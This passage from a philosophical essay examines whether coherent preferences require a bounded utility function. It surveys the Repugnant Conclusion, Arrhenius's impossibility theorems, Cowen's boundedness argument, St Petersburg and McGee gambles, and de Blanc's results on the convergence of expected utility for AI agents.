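| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 40 | 70 | 140,000 |
| B | 2,000 people at 80 | 80 | 160,000 |

The extra people in A+ have lives well worth living and their existence harms no one, so A+ seems at least as good as A. B has as many people as A+, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. It follows that B is better than A.

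Plenty of people could live with that. But the same reasoning applies to B. Add 2,000 people at 32, which is again 40% of the existing level, and then level everyone out at 64. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare by 0.8, so after 20 rounds there are

1,000 × 2^20 ≈ 1.05 billion people, each with a welfare of 100 × 0.8^20 ≈ 1.15.

Call this population Z. Total welfare has risen from 100,000 to about 1.2 billion, but nobody's life is much better than no life at all. If every round was an improvement, Z is better than A, which is the kind of ranking people find repugnant in the Repugnant Conclusion.

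Four judgements are each attractive alone but contradict one another when combined. First, adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, gives a population at least as good as the original. Second, among populations of the same size, an equal one with higher average welfare is better than an unequal one. Third, Z is not better than A. Fourth, "at least as good as" is transitive. A person who holds all four has no utility function, bounded or unbounded, because it would have to assign Z a higher value than A and also a value no higher than A. The contradiction doesn't involve gambles, so no attitude to risk can remove it.

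The argument can also be made in a single round. In the version Nebel (2015) sets out in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, ten billion people at 100 are joined by a much larger number at 1, and everyone then moves to 2. If 990 billion people join, the average before levelling is 1.99, so the move to 2 raises the average and removes all inequality. Using one round avoids the worry that each of the 20 rounds introduces a small error. The long version, however, doesn't require anyone to approve of adding a huge number of barely worthwhile lives to an excellent population, because every group that joins is 40% as well off as the people already there.

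Some people hope to avoid the paradox by denying that population size matters. John Broome calls this the Intuition of Neutrality: adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. But if neutral means equally good, A+ is exactly as good as A, and the paradox's chain of comparisons still holds. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) explains that neutrality also conflicts with another judgement that hardly anyone would give up. It is surely better to add 1,000 people with very good lives, at 90, to A than to add 1,000 people with poor lives, at 1. Yet if both additions are neutral, the two resulting populations are equally good.

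### Why "not worse" is not enough

Parfit himself tried to avoid the conclusion by questioning the step from A to A+. Most people find it obvious that A+ is not *worse* than A, since nobody in A+ has anything to complain of. But the argument requires A+ to be *at least as good* as A, which Parfit suggested is a stronger claim.

Nebel illustrates the gap with Einstein and Bach. Perhaps neither was the greater genius, but they weren't equally great either. If they had been, a slightly improved Bach, one who lived to finish *The Art of the Fugue*, would have been a greater genius than Einstein, and that doesn't seem to follow. So the real Bach was not a lesser genius than Einstein, and the improved Bach would have been greater than the real one, but he might still not have surpassed Einstein. The paradox disappears if A, A+ and B are related in the same way as Einstein, Bach and the improved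 Bach. B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, but B need not be better than A.

Parfit's way out is impossible if any two populations must be ranked as better, worse or equally good, because "not worse" then means "at least as good". It therefore requires giving up completeness. That may be reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone hoping to preserve a utility function, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires completeness. A person who follows Parfit avoids contradicting herself but still has no single utility function that represents what she thinks. The gap in her preferences therefore supports the modest conclusion as well as a contradiction would.

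Several economists and philosophers have turned Parfit's suggestion into a theory, which Nebel calls critical-band utilitarianism. It uses a range of critical levels, such as every level from 0 to 5. For each level c in the range, a population's score is the sum of its members' welfare after subtracting c from each person's. One population is at least as good as another only if its score is at least as high for every c. When c is 0, Z scores 1.2 billion and A scores 100,000. When c is 5, Z scores about −4 billion and A scores 95,000. Since Z scores higher at one level and lower at another, it is neither better nor worse than A, nor exactly as good.

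The theory still ranks populations far down the chain above the original 1,000 people at 100. After 13 rounds there are about 8.2 million people at 5.5, and they score higher than the original population at every level in the band from 0 to 5. At the next round, welfare falls to 4.4 and the theory no longer ranks the two populations. A wider band would stop the chain sooner, but then adding people with fairly good lives would no longer count as an improvement.

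Nebel points out two other problems with a band that starts at 0. A large enough number of mediocre lives is *not worse* than any number of excellent ones, and adding people who suffer is sometimes not worse than adding people whose lives are worth living. Raising the bottom of the band to 3 removes the first problem for lives below that level but makes the second more serious. Adding a person at 1 then makes things worse at every critical level, and adding three such people is worse than adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than no life.

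Broome objects that the band is also arbitrary, and Nebel agrees. Imprecise comparisons usually involve values of different kinds, such as honour and love in Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and staying at home with his mother. But A and A+ differ only in how many people have lives worth living, so it is hard to see why comparing them would be imprecise. Nebel prefers to locate the imprecision in welfare itself. On the theory he suggests, no population of lives barely worth living, however large, could contain more welfare than a population of excellent lives. That blocks the single-round version of the paradox at the levelling step, because levelling removes the excellent lives from A+. The theory also contradicts the paradox's assumption that welfare fits on one numerical scale.

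### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

A person might instead reject mere addition and accept that adding mediocre lives to a population of excellent ones makes it worse. The average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, implies this and puts A above both A+ and Z.

But the average view also implies that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. In A, 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. Adding 1,000 people at 40 lowers the average to 70, while adding 100 people at −100 lowers it only to about 82. On the average view, adding the 100 people who suffer is therefore better.

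Even without assuming mere addition, we can show that avoiding both conclusions is difficult. The argument starts from A again and assumes that any two populations can be compared.

Suppose population A has 1,000 people at welfare 100. The first change is raising them all to 110 and adding one person at −1. A big gain for 1,000 people seems to be worth the existence of one slightly bad life, so this is at least as good as A. The second change is replacing the person at −1 with 110,000 people at 1. If adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good ones, the new population is at least as good as the one before. Its average welfare is about 1.98. Putting everyone at 2 instead raises the average and removes the inequality, so the result is better. By transitivity, 111,000 people at 2 are better than 1,000 people at 100. The same steps work for a starting population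 of any size and welfare level, as long as the first gain is big enough to make up for the one bad life.

Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems along these lines, mostly from weaker conditions. One of them is that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five of the following:

1. If two populations are the same size and one is perfectly equal, it is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
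2. There is some number of people such that lifting that many lives from barely worth living to excellent makes up for a slight loss to one other person, however well or badly off that person is.
3. A slight loss to one person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
4. There is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never preferable to adding lives worth living, however many of the latter there are.
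5. For any existing population, adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

These conditions are hard to reject. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can still want the fifth, because it rules out only cases where barely worthwhile lives both outweigh excellent lives and make up for terrible ones. The fourth rules out only an extreme version of the Sadistic Conclusion. The second and third require only slight sacrifices, in return for benefits to as many people as one likes.

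Arrhenius and colleagues write that such theorems appear to show that our considered moral beliefs are mutually inconsistent, so at least one of them is false. They also list theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, along with the drawbacks of each. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly, so that the theory behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Both this theory and one that subtracts a single critical level from everyone's welfare imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Theories that weight people by their rank within the population do better in this respect, but some of them recommend taking from the worst off to give to the best off.

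This is strong evidence for the second step of the argument, with one qualification. The theorems are about rankings that satisfy a set of general principles, and a person who finds each principle plausible on first hearing may not have a settled preference for every case it covers. After seeing the proof, she might say that she never really believed one of the principles. In that case, the proof has led her to correct a mistake about what she values, which Yudkowsky's principle allows.

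### Limits on value are part of the conflict

The economist Tyler Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argued that people's intuitions about limiting how much numbers count are inconsistent with one another. This matters because such limits might otherwise seem to solve the problems discussed so far, which came from letting numbers count without limit.

Cowen considers theories that rank outcomes by weighing several values, such as total welfare, culture and dignity, and he sets four conditions on them. The theory must rank all outcomes. More total welfare must make an outcome better in at least one respect. No single value may be able to outweigh all the others no matter how badly an outcome does on them. And however much of a value there already is, a large enough addition must still be worth more than some improvement in the other values. He thinks the last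 two conditions both express ideas about boundedness, since they prevent a value from becoming infinitely important or infinitely unimportant.

No theory meets all four. Suppose the value of an outcome is its score for culture plus some function f of its total welfare, and that one outcome scores 2 points higher on culture than another. If f has no upper limit, enough welfare in the second outcome makes up this difference, or any larger one. If f never exceeds 1, no amount of welfare makes up the difference. But once f reaches 0.9, a gain of 0.2 in culture is worth more than any further increase in welfare, however large. Making f rise more slowly doesn't help, because f still either has an upper limit or has none.

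Cowen compares his result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. People already knew that majority rule can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and Arrow showed that this was one case of a general difficulty in combining people's rankings. Cowen thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is likewise one case of a general difficulty in combining values. He criticizes declaring some outcomes incomparable as "a surrender, not a solution", because nobody would have found the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant without comparing the two populations. Theories such as Kant's or Robert Nozick's avoid the problem by giving total welfare no weight, and Ng avoids it by denying that anything except welfare matters.

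As he says, his limits concern trade-offs between values, not gambles. But a utility function has to rank sure outcomes as well as gambles, so anyone who shares all of these intuitions has no utility function. One of the conflicting intuitions is that a value must never stop mattering, and anyone who caps the contribution of welfare has to overrule it. This weakens the ambitious conclusion, because bounded utility favours one side of the conflict instead of settling it neutrally.

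A bounded utility function doesn't even guarantee avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. It can rank sure outcomes exactly as the total view does, which places Z above A. To reverse that ranking, a theory has to cap the contribution of total welfare and weigh it against something else. The philosopher Larry Temkin considered such a theory, in which total welfare can add only so many points to an outcome's score.

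We can see what happens by letting average welfare be the competing value, as Cowen's treatment allows. Suppose that, when total welfare T is positive, the value of a population is

average welfare + 50 × T / (T + 100,000).

The second term never exceeds 50, so if there is also a limit to how good a life can be, value has an upper bound. A scores 100 + 25 = 125 and Z scores about 51, so the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But A+ scores only 99, so under the formula, adding 1,000 people with good lives makes things much worse. Adding a single person at −100 instead would give a score of 124.8. The formula therefore ranks creating one miserable person above creating 1,000 people with lives well worth living, which is the Sadistic Conclusion.

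*Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, a later paper by Cowen (2001), calls capped welfare unconvincing. Cowen argued that with a cap, an additional happy life must eventually be worth nothing or next to nothing, which he took to conflict with mere addition. Strictly speaking, a cap needn't conflict with it, since every extra life is still an improvement on the scale N / (N + 1), where N is the number of people in billions. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that our own lives would be worth almost nothing if we discovered enough people on other planets. On that scale, eight billion people contribute 0.89 if they are alone in the universe, but only about 0.000008 if a trillion people exist elsewhere. The defender of unbounded utility made the same objection when she argued that distant strangers shouldn't affect the value of saving a child here.

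### Limiting the populations instead

Cowen's alternative was to leave the value of lives uncapped and limit how large a population we are willing to consider. He noticed that the Repugnant Conclusion works like Pascal's Wager. Pascal's argument for believing in God works even if heaven has only finite value. If an unbeliever's life is worth k and God exists with probability p, a heaven worth more than k / p makes belief the better bet, and one can choose heaven's value after k and p are known. In the Repugnant Conclusion, we likewise choose the size of the population after we know how poor the lives are. Cowen observed that most people, judging as impartial observers, would refuse a gamble that ends the world with probability 0.9999 and otherwise creates infinite utility. If we distrust infinity there, he argued, we should also be suspicious of numbers chosen to be as large as the argument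 needs.

Fixing the largest population in advance changes what the total view implies. If the limit is a trillion people and a life barely worth living has a welfare of 0.5, no permitted population of such lives has a total welfare above half a trillion. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of one trillion, so even the total view prefers them. Arrhenius and colleagues make a related point about climate policy, which some people have thought requires a complete theory of population. They report that a ranking can satisfy bounded versions of all the conditions in the impossibility theorems, and suggest that this may be all that policy requires.

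This reply helps a government choosing a carbon tax, but it helps less in the dispute over utility. Someone who refuses to consider more than a trillion people has not said whether her utility is bounded. If her intuitions conflict only at populations that large, her judgements about smaller ones may be consistent, but she lacks a consistent way to extend them. The mugger's offer then concerns the larger populations, which she has declined to rank.

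### Repugnant implications of the rival theories

The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson question whether the Repugnant Conclusion should count against a theory. Parfit compared two whole populations, but Spears and Budolfson think a better definition would also include cases where we add one of two groups to people who already exist. Arrhenius and colleagues explain that the average view and other theories that supposedly avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply it in these cases.

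For example, suppose a million people already exist with a welfare of −10, and we can add either 1,000 people at 100 or ten million people at 1. Adding the 1,000 raises the average only to about −9.9, because there are so few of them, while adding the ten million raises it to 0. On the average view, we should therefore add the ten million. W. S. Anglin noticed this kind of implication in 1977, seven years before Parfit's book appeared.

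One could answer that the added version is less repugnant than the original because the ten million dilute a great deal of misery. It isn't clear why this should matter to someone who objects to preferring masses of poor lives to a few excellent ones, since the people who are suffering remain as badly off as before.

If Spears and Budolfson are right, the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion conflicts with more theories than people had thought, including theories devised to respect it. That would also make the conflict easier to resolve, because an intuition that rules out almost every theory is no longer a good reason to reject any particular one. Some population ethicists now think the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and others think it wouldn't matter much if it were.

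A person who came to agree with them could drop her judgement that Z is not better than A and keep the other three. The total view satisfies all three, so they are consistent, and her intuitions about aggregation would no longer conflict. She still might not have a utility function to preserve, because the total view doesn't determine how she ranks gambles.

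## The view that coherent preferences must have bounded utility

Some decision theorists argue for bounded utility without relying on intuitions about populations. They extend the usual axioms to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes and show that anyone whose preferences obey the extended axioms has a bounded utility function. If they are right, someone with unbounded utility has incoherent preferences, as Allais's subjects did, and can't defend them by appealing to the principle that the utility function is not up for grabs.

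### The St Petersburg gamble and Savage's axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms permit unbounded utility, but they only cover gambles with finitely many outcomes. They don't connect a person's preferences about gambles with infinitely many outcomes to her other preferences, so we can't use her utility function to predict how she would rank those gambles.

The best-known gamble of this kind is the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is

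1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024).

To solve this, Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows only with its logarithm. If we use logarithms to base 2, the prizes have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as $4 for certain. But the problem comes back if the prizes grow faster. A prize of 2^(2^n) dollars for heads on toss n has a utility of 2^n, so the expected utility is infinite again. Any utility function without an upper limit has the same problem, because we can choose prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on.

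An infinite expected utility is strange but not contradictory until we add P7, the seventh of Leonard Savage's axioms. Under P7, a person who likes gamble f at least as much as every possible outcome of gamble g must like f at least as much as g. Likewise, if she likes every possible outcome of g at least as much as f, she must like g at least as much as f. The axiom also applies when she compares gambles on the assumption that some event has happened. Savage needed it to extend expected utility from gambles with finitely many outcomes to those with infinitely many.

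To see why P7 rules out unbounded utility, let S be a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If we cancel all the prizes after the nth toss, the remaining gamble has expected utility n. S is at least as good as that gamble for every n, so S is better than any prize, however large. Now let S+ be the same gamble as S with the lowest prize raised from 2 to 3. S is better than every outcome of S+, so by P7 it is at least as good as S+. But S+ gives a better prize half the time and the same prize otherwise, so by Savage's version of independence it is strictly better than S, which is a contradiction.

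If utility is bounded, nobody can construct S. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes the bound to two features of Savage's framework. The framework contains infinitely many separate events, each with positive probability, and it requires a person to have preferences about every possible way of assigning outcomes to events. This requirement is strong, and many people who reply to the argument reject it.

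### Two gambles that are each better than the other

A related contradiction arises without Savage's framework or even a utility function. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes X0, X1, X2 and so on, where X1 is better than X0 and, from X1 onward, an even chance of X0 or the next outcome is better than the current one for certain. Utilities of 0, 3, 9, 27 and so on fit, since half of 9 is more than 3 and half of 27 is more than 9. Anyone whose utility is unbounded above has such a series.

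Let G be a gamble that gives X1 with probability 1/2, X2 with probability 1/4, X3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Let H be the gamble we get by improving every prize in G, replacing X1 with an even chance of X0 or X2, X2 with an even chance of X0 or X3, and so on. The probability of X0 in H is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability in G | Probability in H |
|---|---|---|---|
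| X0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X1 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X2 | 9 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| X3 | 27 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X4 | 81 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The later rows are also the same for both gambles. H should be better than G, because we replaced every outcome with a better one. But H is just G with X0 in place of X1, so G should be better than H.

Apart from the series itself, the argument assumes that a person can't strictly prefer each of two gambles to the other, that only the final probabilities matter, and that she has preferences about G and H at all. It also assumes the dominance principle that replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if the gamble has infinitely many parts. It doesn't assume completeness or transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas use a very similar argument against recklessness.

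If utility is bounded, the series must end, because each outcome has to be more than twice as far above X0 as the one before. If X1 is 3 units above X0 and nothing is more than 100 units above X0, the series ends by X6, since X7 would have to be more than 192 units above. On the scale N / (N + 1), with X0 an empty world and X1 a billion lives, the series can't reach X2, because an even chance of any population is worth less than 0.5, and so less than X1.

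The contradiction also disappears if the series is finite. Suppose X10 is the last outcome, G gives it with probability 1/512, and we improve every outcome except X10. The new gamble loses a 1/2 chance of X1, a chance worth 1.5, but gains an extra 1/1,024 chance of X10, a chance worth about 58, so it is better than the original. As the series gets longer, this gain comes from a larger last prize with a smaller probability, and an infinite series has no last prize to provide it. A critic of the dominance principle can therefore say that we believe it because of finite cases, where it works because of a gain that is missing in the infinite case.

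Such a critic has a harder time if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, as the total view implies when lives can have negative welfare. Consider a gamble with the following utilities and probabilities:

- 1 with probability 1/2
- −2 with probability 1/4
- 7 with probability 1/8
- −14 with probability 1/16
- 31 with probability 1/32

The pattern continues, with each negative utility twice the size of the positive one before it. If we group the outcomes in pairs from the beginning, the first pair averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, and so does every later pair, so the gamble seems no better than 0. If we instead set aside the first outcome, which is worth 1, and pair up the rest, the pair of −2 and 7 averages 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 7 = 1, and so does every later pair, so the gamble seems at least as good as 1.

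This time we made only two assumptions. The first is that preferences are transitive. The second is that a gamble is at least as good as some outcome if every part of the gamble is, and no better than that outcome if no part is. The second assumption is very hard to deny. Someone who rejects it might prefer a sure outcome to a gamble even though she likes each part of the gamble at least as much as the sure outcome.

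### McGee's bets

Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* describes a version of the bets that Vann McGee used in 1999 to argue against unbounded utility. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the bets are in units of utility.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
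| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 0.03125 |

Each bet is favourable on its own. But if you take all of them and the first tails is on toss 3, you gain 9 on the second bet and lose 10 on the third. Whichever toss is the first to land tails, you end up 1 unit worse off. The argument requires unbounded utility because the prizes roughly double with each bet.

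Someone who takes only the first ten bets doesn't face a certain loss. She will almost certainly lose 1, but she has a 1 in 2,048 chance of gaining 3,069, so her expected gain is just under 0.5. As with G and H, the large prize that makes up for the likely loss disappears when the series is infinite.

Yudkowsky concluded that the right decision about infinitely many bets needn't be the limit of the right decisions about finitely many, since the payoff isn't the limit of the finite payoffs either. He would accept some large finite number of the bets and stop. No number is best, but that is also true when someone offers you as many dollars as you ask for. He also thought that bounding utility doesn't solve the underlying problem. Suppose your utility can never exceed 1. Someone can give you 0.5 today and offer to exchange it for 0.75 tomorrow, then 0.875 the next day, and so on. Every exchange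 is an improvement, but if you accept them all, you never collect anything.

In the comments on *Trust in Bayes*, Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent McGee's paper to Yudkowsky, replied that expected utility is a good guide only when the expected value of a whole series of bets equals the sum of the bets' expected values. Bounding utility ensures this for McGee's bets, and giving later rewards less weight solves the problem of the endless exchanges. He allowed that philosophers might justify a wider range of utility functions, but said that ordinary decision theory can't be used with them.

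*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a similar example of endless delay. An artificial agent should take a certain action eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best. The paper excludes such cases by requiring a continuous utility function, which means that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. When there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous function is bounded, but many bounded functions are not continuous. This supports both sides to some extent, because Yudkowsky was right that a bound isn't enough, but the condition that rules out endless delay here implies a bound.

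Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, call requiring bounded utility a "craven line of retreat" from puzzles about infinite decisions. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. She is better off taking each piece, whatever else she takes, yet taking them all is a disaster. The puzzle arises even if Eve's utility is bounded, since there is only one apple. They conclude that rationality doesn't require people to choose the dominant option in every part of an infinite decision. If Eve decides about the pieces one at a time and can't commit herself in advance, they think she could lose Eden without making any irrational choice.

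This is a good reply to McGee. His bets and Eve's apple both involve infinitely many plans, each worse than some other, so no plan is best and a person can't be faulted much for failing to choose the best one.

### Lin's wasted journey

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a case in which that reply is not available. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket, A, for a St Petersburg gamble. The ticket is worth more to her than any sum of money, because the gamble can be cut off after enough tosses to make the expected prize larger than that sum. But the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum is worth more than the ticket, and no price is exactly right.

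Someone in Long Beach offers Lin $100 plus ticket B, which is for an identical gamble with a different coin, in exchange for her ticket A. The round trip costs $50. Since the tickets are equally good and she would come out $50 ahead, she goes. There she learns that B has paid $16. The swap would now give her $116, while A, whose result she doesn't know, is still worth more to her than any sum of money. She keeps A and goes home $50 poorer.

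The same thing would have happened whatever B had paid, and Lin could have worked this out before leaving home. Staying there was certain to be better than going and keeping A, and no other plan was certain to be better than staying. If Lin's utility were bounded, A would have a finite price, and she would swap whenever B's prize plus $100 exceeded that price.

Lin might look ahead and stay at home. But suppose the stranger will come to her unless she pays $50 to avoid him. If he comes, he will tell her what A has paid and offer her B for A and $100. She knows that she would accept, because any result for A will disappoint her. She now thinks B minus $100 is worse than A minus $50, so she pays $50 not to receive free information. She could also make a plan and stick to it even when she no longer likes it, but Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up on letting decision theory guide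 her.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. On this principle, if a person will like one option at least as much as another whatever the answer to some question turns out to be, she should like it at least as much now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. The version for finitely many answers is central to expected utility theory. They argue that the main reasons for accepting that version, such as that one shouldn't pay to avoid information, apply equally to infinitely many answers. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary, since nobody has a finite list of everything she might see when she looks out of the window.

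This argument is stronger than McGee's, but it is directed at people who accept the finite principle. Some decision theorists already reject that principle because they think rational people can care about risk in ways that violate independence. Others think rationality doesn't require a person's choices at different times to be consistent with each other. If they are right, Lin may have made no mistake.

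Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that utility has to be bounded. They think the usual arguments for bounds are weak, including the claims that bounded functions are psychologically realistic and that they make the mathematics easier. The infinite version of independence excludes an endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline, but it allows infinitely valuable outcomes. For example, suppose Maggie may go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always chooses the option with the highest probability of the aquarium, and considers the probability of the park only to break ties. Any chance of the aquarium, however small, is better for her than the park, so her preferences violate continuity and no ordinary utility function represents them, though a pair of bounded numbers does. In general, Russell and Isaacs show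 that complete and transitive preferences satisfy this principle exactly when they can be represented by lists of bounded numbers, possibly infinitely long, in which earlier numbers take absolute priority over later ones.

The conclusion that utility must be bounded also depends on continuity. A person who keeps continuity needs only one number for each outcome, and these numbers must be bounded. A person who gives up continuity can rank one kind of good infinitely far above another, but there must be a highest kind, and its value must be bounded too. Giving up continuity therefore won't appeal to someone who wants unbounded utility because every additional life matters as much as the last.

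### Admitting only gambles with finite expected utility

A defender of unbounded utility can answer that a person needn't have preferences about G, H or Lin's ticket. She could restrict her preferences to gambles whose expected utility is finite even when gains and losses are added separately. Any finite mixture of such gambles also has finite expected utility, so she can still combine them in the ordinary way. The restriction also allows many gambles with infinitely many outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms along these lines to allow unbounded utility and the better-behaved infinite games.

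For example, suppose a gamble gives X1 with probability 3/4, X2 with probability 3/16, X3 with probability 3/64, and so on. If their utilities are 3, 9, 27, and so on, the expected utility is 9. Replacing each outcome with an even chance of X0 or the next outcome raises it to 13.5. The change is an improvement, as the dominance principle requires, and no contradiction follows.

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* also lets utility be unbounded, but adds a second term, called a "bubble in preferences", for the part of a gamble's value that comes from unbounded utility. The preferences maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense only if the bubble is zero.

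Peter de Blanc proved that infinite expected utilities arise from a standard way of assigning probabilities, which makes the restriction less plausible than it would be if they arose only in invented games. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) considers an agent that puts numbers into an unknown function and cares about the output. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far. These probabilities can't be too small, because some computable function of a program's position in a list of all programs must be a lower limit on its probability. The priors based on program length that Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote about Pascal's mugging meet this condition.

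The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs in the list produces on a certain untested input. B(j) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many j. For each program, one can write another that agrees with everything observed so far but then gives an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute terms, as the first program's output. The probabilities of these new hypotheses can't shrink faster than some computable function, while their utilities grow as fast as B(j). Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute size for infinitely many of them, so the sum can't converge. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

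de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility is unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if it is also unbounded below, it is undefined. De Blanc admits that one of his assumptions is questionable, namely that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares this to caring about one's perception of one's family and friends instead of about them.

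This problem is harder for altruists to avoid. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a short unfinished note, describes a program that reproduces all of your observations so far and then simulates a long happy human life m↑↑↑m times, where m can be any whole number and the arrows are Knuth's notation for enormous numbers. As m increases, the program's probability falls only in proportion to 1/m, while the number of lives grows much faster, as in Pascal's mugging. If utility is the sum of welfare, the expected utility of every decision diverges. The argument supposes that the universe could be a computer program in which some calculations count as real events and others don't, an assumption the note calls potentially weird.

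If a person's beliefs make the expected utility of every option diverge, the restriction to finite expected utilities excludes everything she could do. De Blanc mentions that she could avoid this by giving no probability to some computable hypotheses, or by adopting a utility function that no program can compute. For instance, if the utility of a series of observations is the length of the shortest program that produces it, every policy has a finite expected utility even though utility is unbounded, but nobody has values like that. The first option is more promising, but it requires probabilities that fall faster than utilities rise, and the leverage penalty does not justify them. De Blanc thinks that the simplest approach may be to bound utility.

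### Infinite numbers as expected values

Other theorists keep unbounded utility and accept gambles like G, but compare them by a new method. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the St Petersburg gamble a definite infinite value using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers such as ω as well as the ordinary ones. The value is log2(ω), rounded down. Roughly, ω is a cut-off for the size of the prize. About log2(ω) powers of two lie below it, and each adds one unit to the gamble's value.

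This allows comparisons that ordinary arithmetic doesn't. A half chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble is worth half as much as playing it, whereas both would normally have an expected value of infinity. However, this again violates continuity. A sure gain of ω is so much greater than the gamble's value, log2(ω), that any ordinary positive probability of gaining ω, even one in a trillion or smaller, is better than the gamble.

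If we apply this method to G and H, they have the same terms except that G has a half chance of X1 and H has a half chance of X0, so G is worth 1.5 more. But H is G with every outcome replaced by something better, so using this method means rejecting the dominance principle.

Russell and Isaacs had already raised an objection to every theory of this type. Suppose some sure outcome is worth as much as the St Petersburg gamble. If the outcome's value is infinite, it is better than every prize the gamble could give, so it should be better than the gamble. If its value is finite, the gamble is better. Setting the value at log2(ω) doesn't avoid this problem. A defender of the hyperreal method has to say that a sure outcome can be better than every prize a gamble could give and still be no better than the gamble. That is hard to believe, although someone already willing to reject dominance for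 infinite gambles may accept it.

### Whether anyone faces such gambles

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky quotes with approval, thought that paradoxes like these come from treating an infinite set as complete. He allowed infinities in probability theory only as limits of well-defined finite calculations. On this view, we should compare G and H with the series stopped at X10 or X1,000, where no contradiction arises. Human beings have finite brains and perhaps finitely many possible futures, so it may seem that they never need more than these finite comparisons.

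But if only finitely many outcomes are possible, one of them is best, and a person's utility has an upper limit whatever her values are. The defender of unbounded utility would be relying on a fact about the universe that makes her view indistinguishable from the bounded view. She also has to be certain of that fact, because if she gives even a one-in-a-trillion probability to facing G, every option that leaves that chance in place has infinite expected utility. Nick Bostrom has argued that it is unreasonable to assume that the universe is finite. Yudkowsky, who calls himself an "infinite set atheist", agreed that this matters in his own work, because nobody should build an AI that breaks down if the universe turns out to be infinite.

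She could instead reply, correctly, that a person only ever considers finitely many possibilities at once. But de Blanc's result implies that if she keeps thinking of new hypotheses, some of them will contribute as much to the calculation as all the earlier ones together, so her decision will depend on when she happens to stop.

Still, many people will find it easier to give up an axiom about gambles with infinitely many outcomes than to accept that utility is bounded. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who says that for any probability above zero, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would rather have that chance of living them than receive $1 for certain. His preferences seem coherent, and unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar, only unbounded utility can represent them. All the gambles he mentions have finitely many outcomes,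 so his preferences can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A problem arises only if we also ask him about a St Petersburg gamble that pays in years of life. He would give up any finite lifespan to play it, and then be disappointed by whatever finite lifespan he won.

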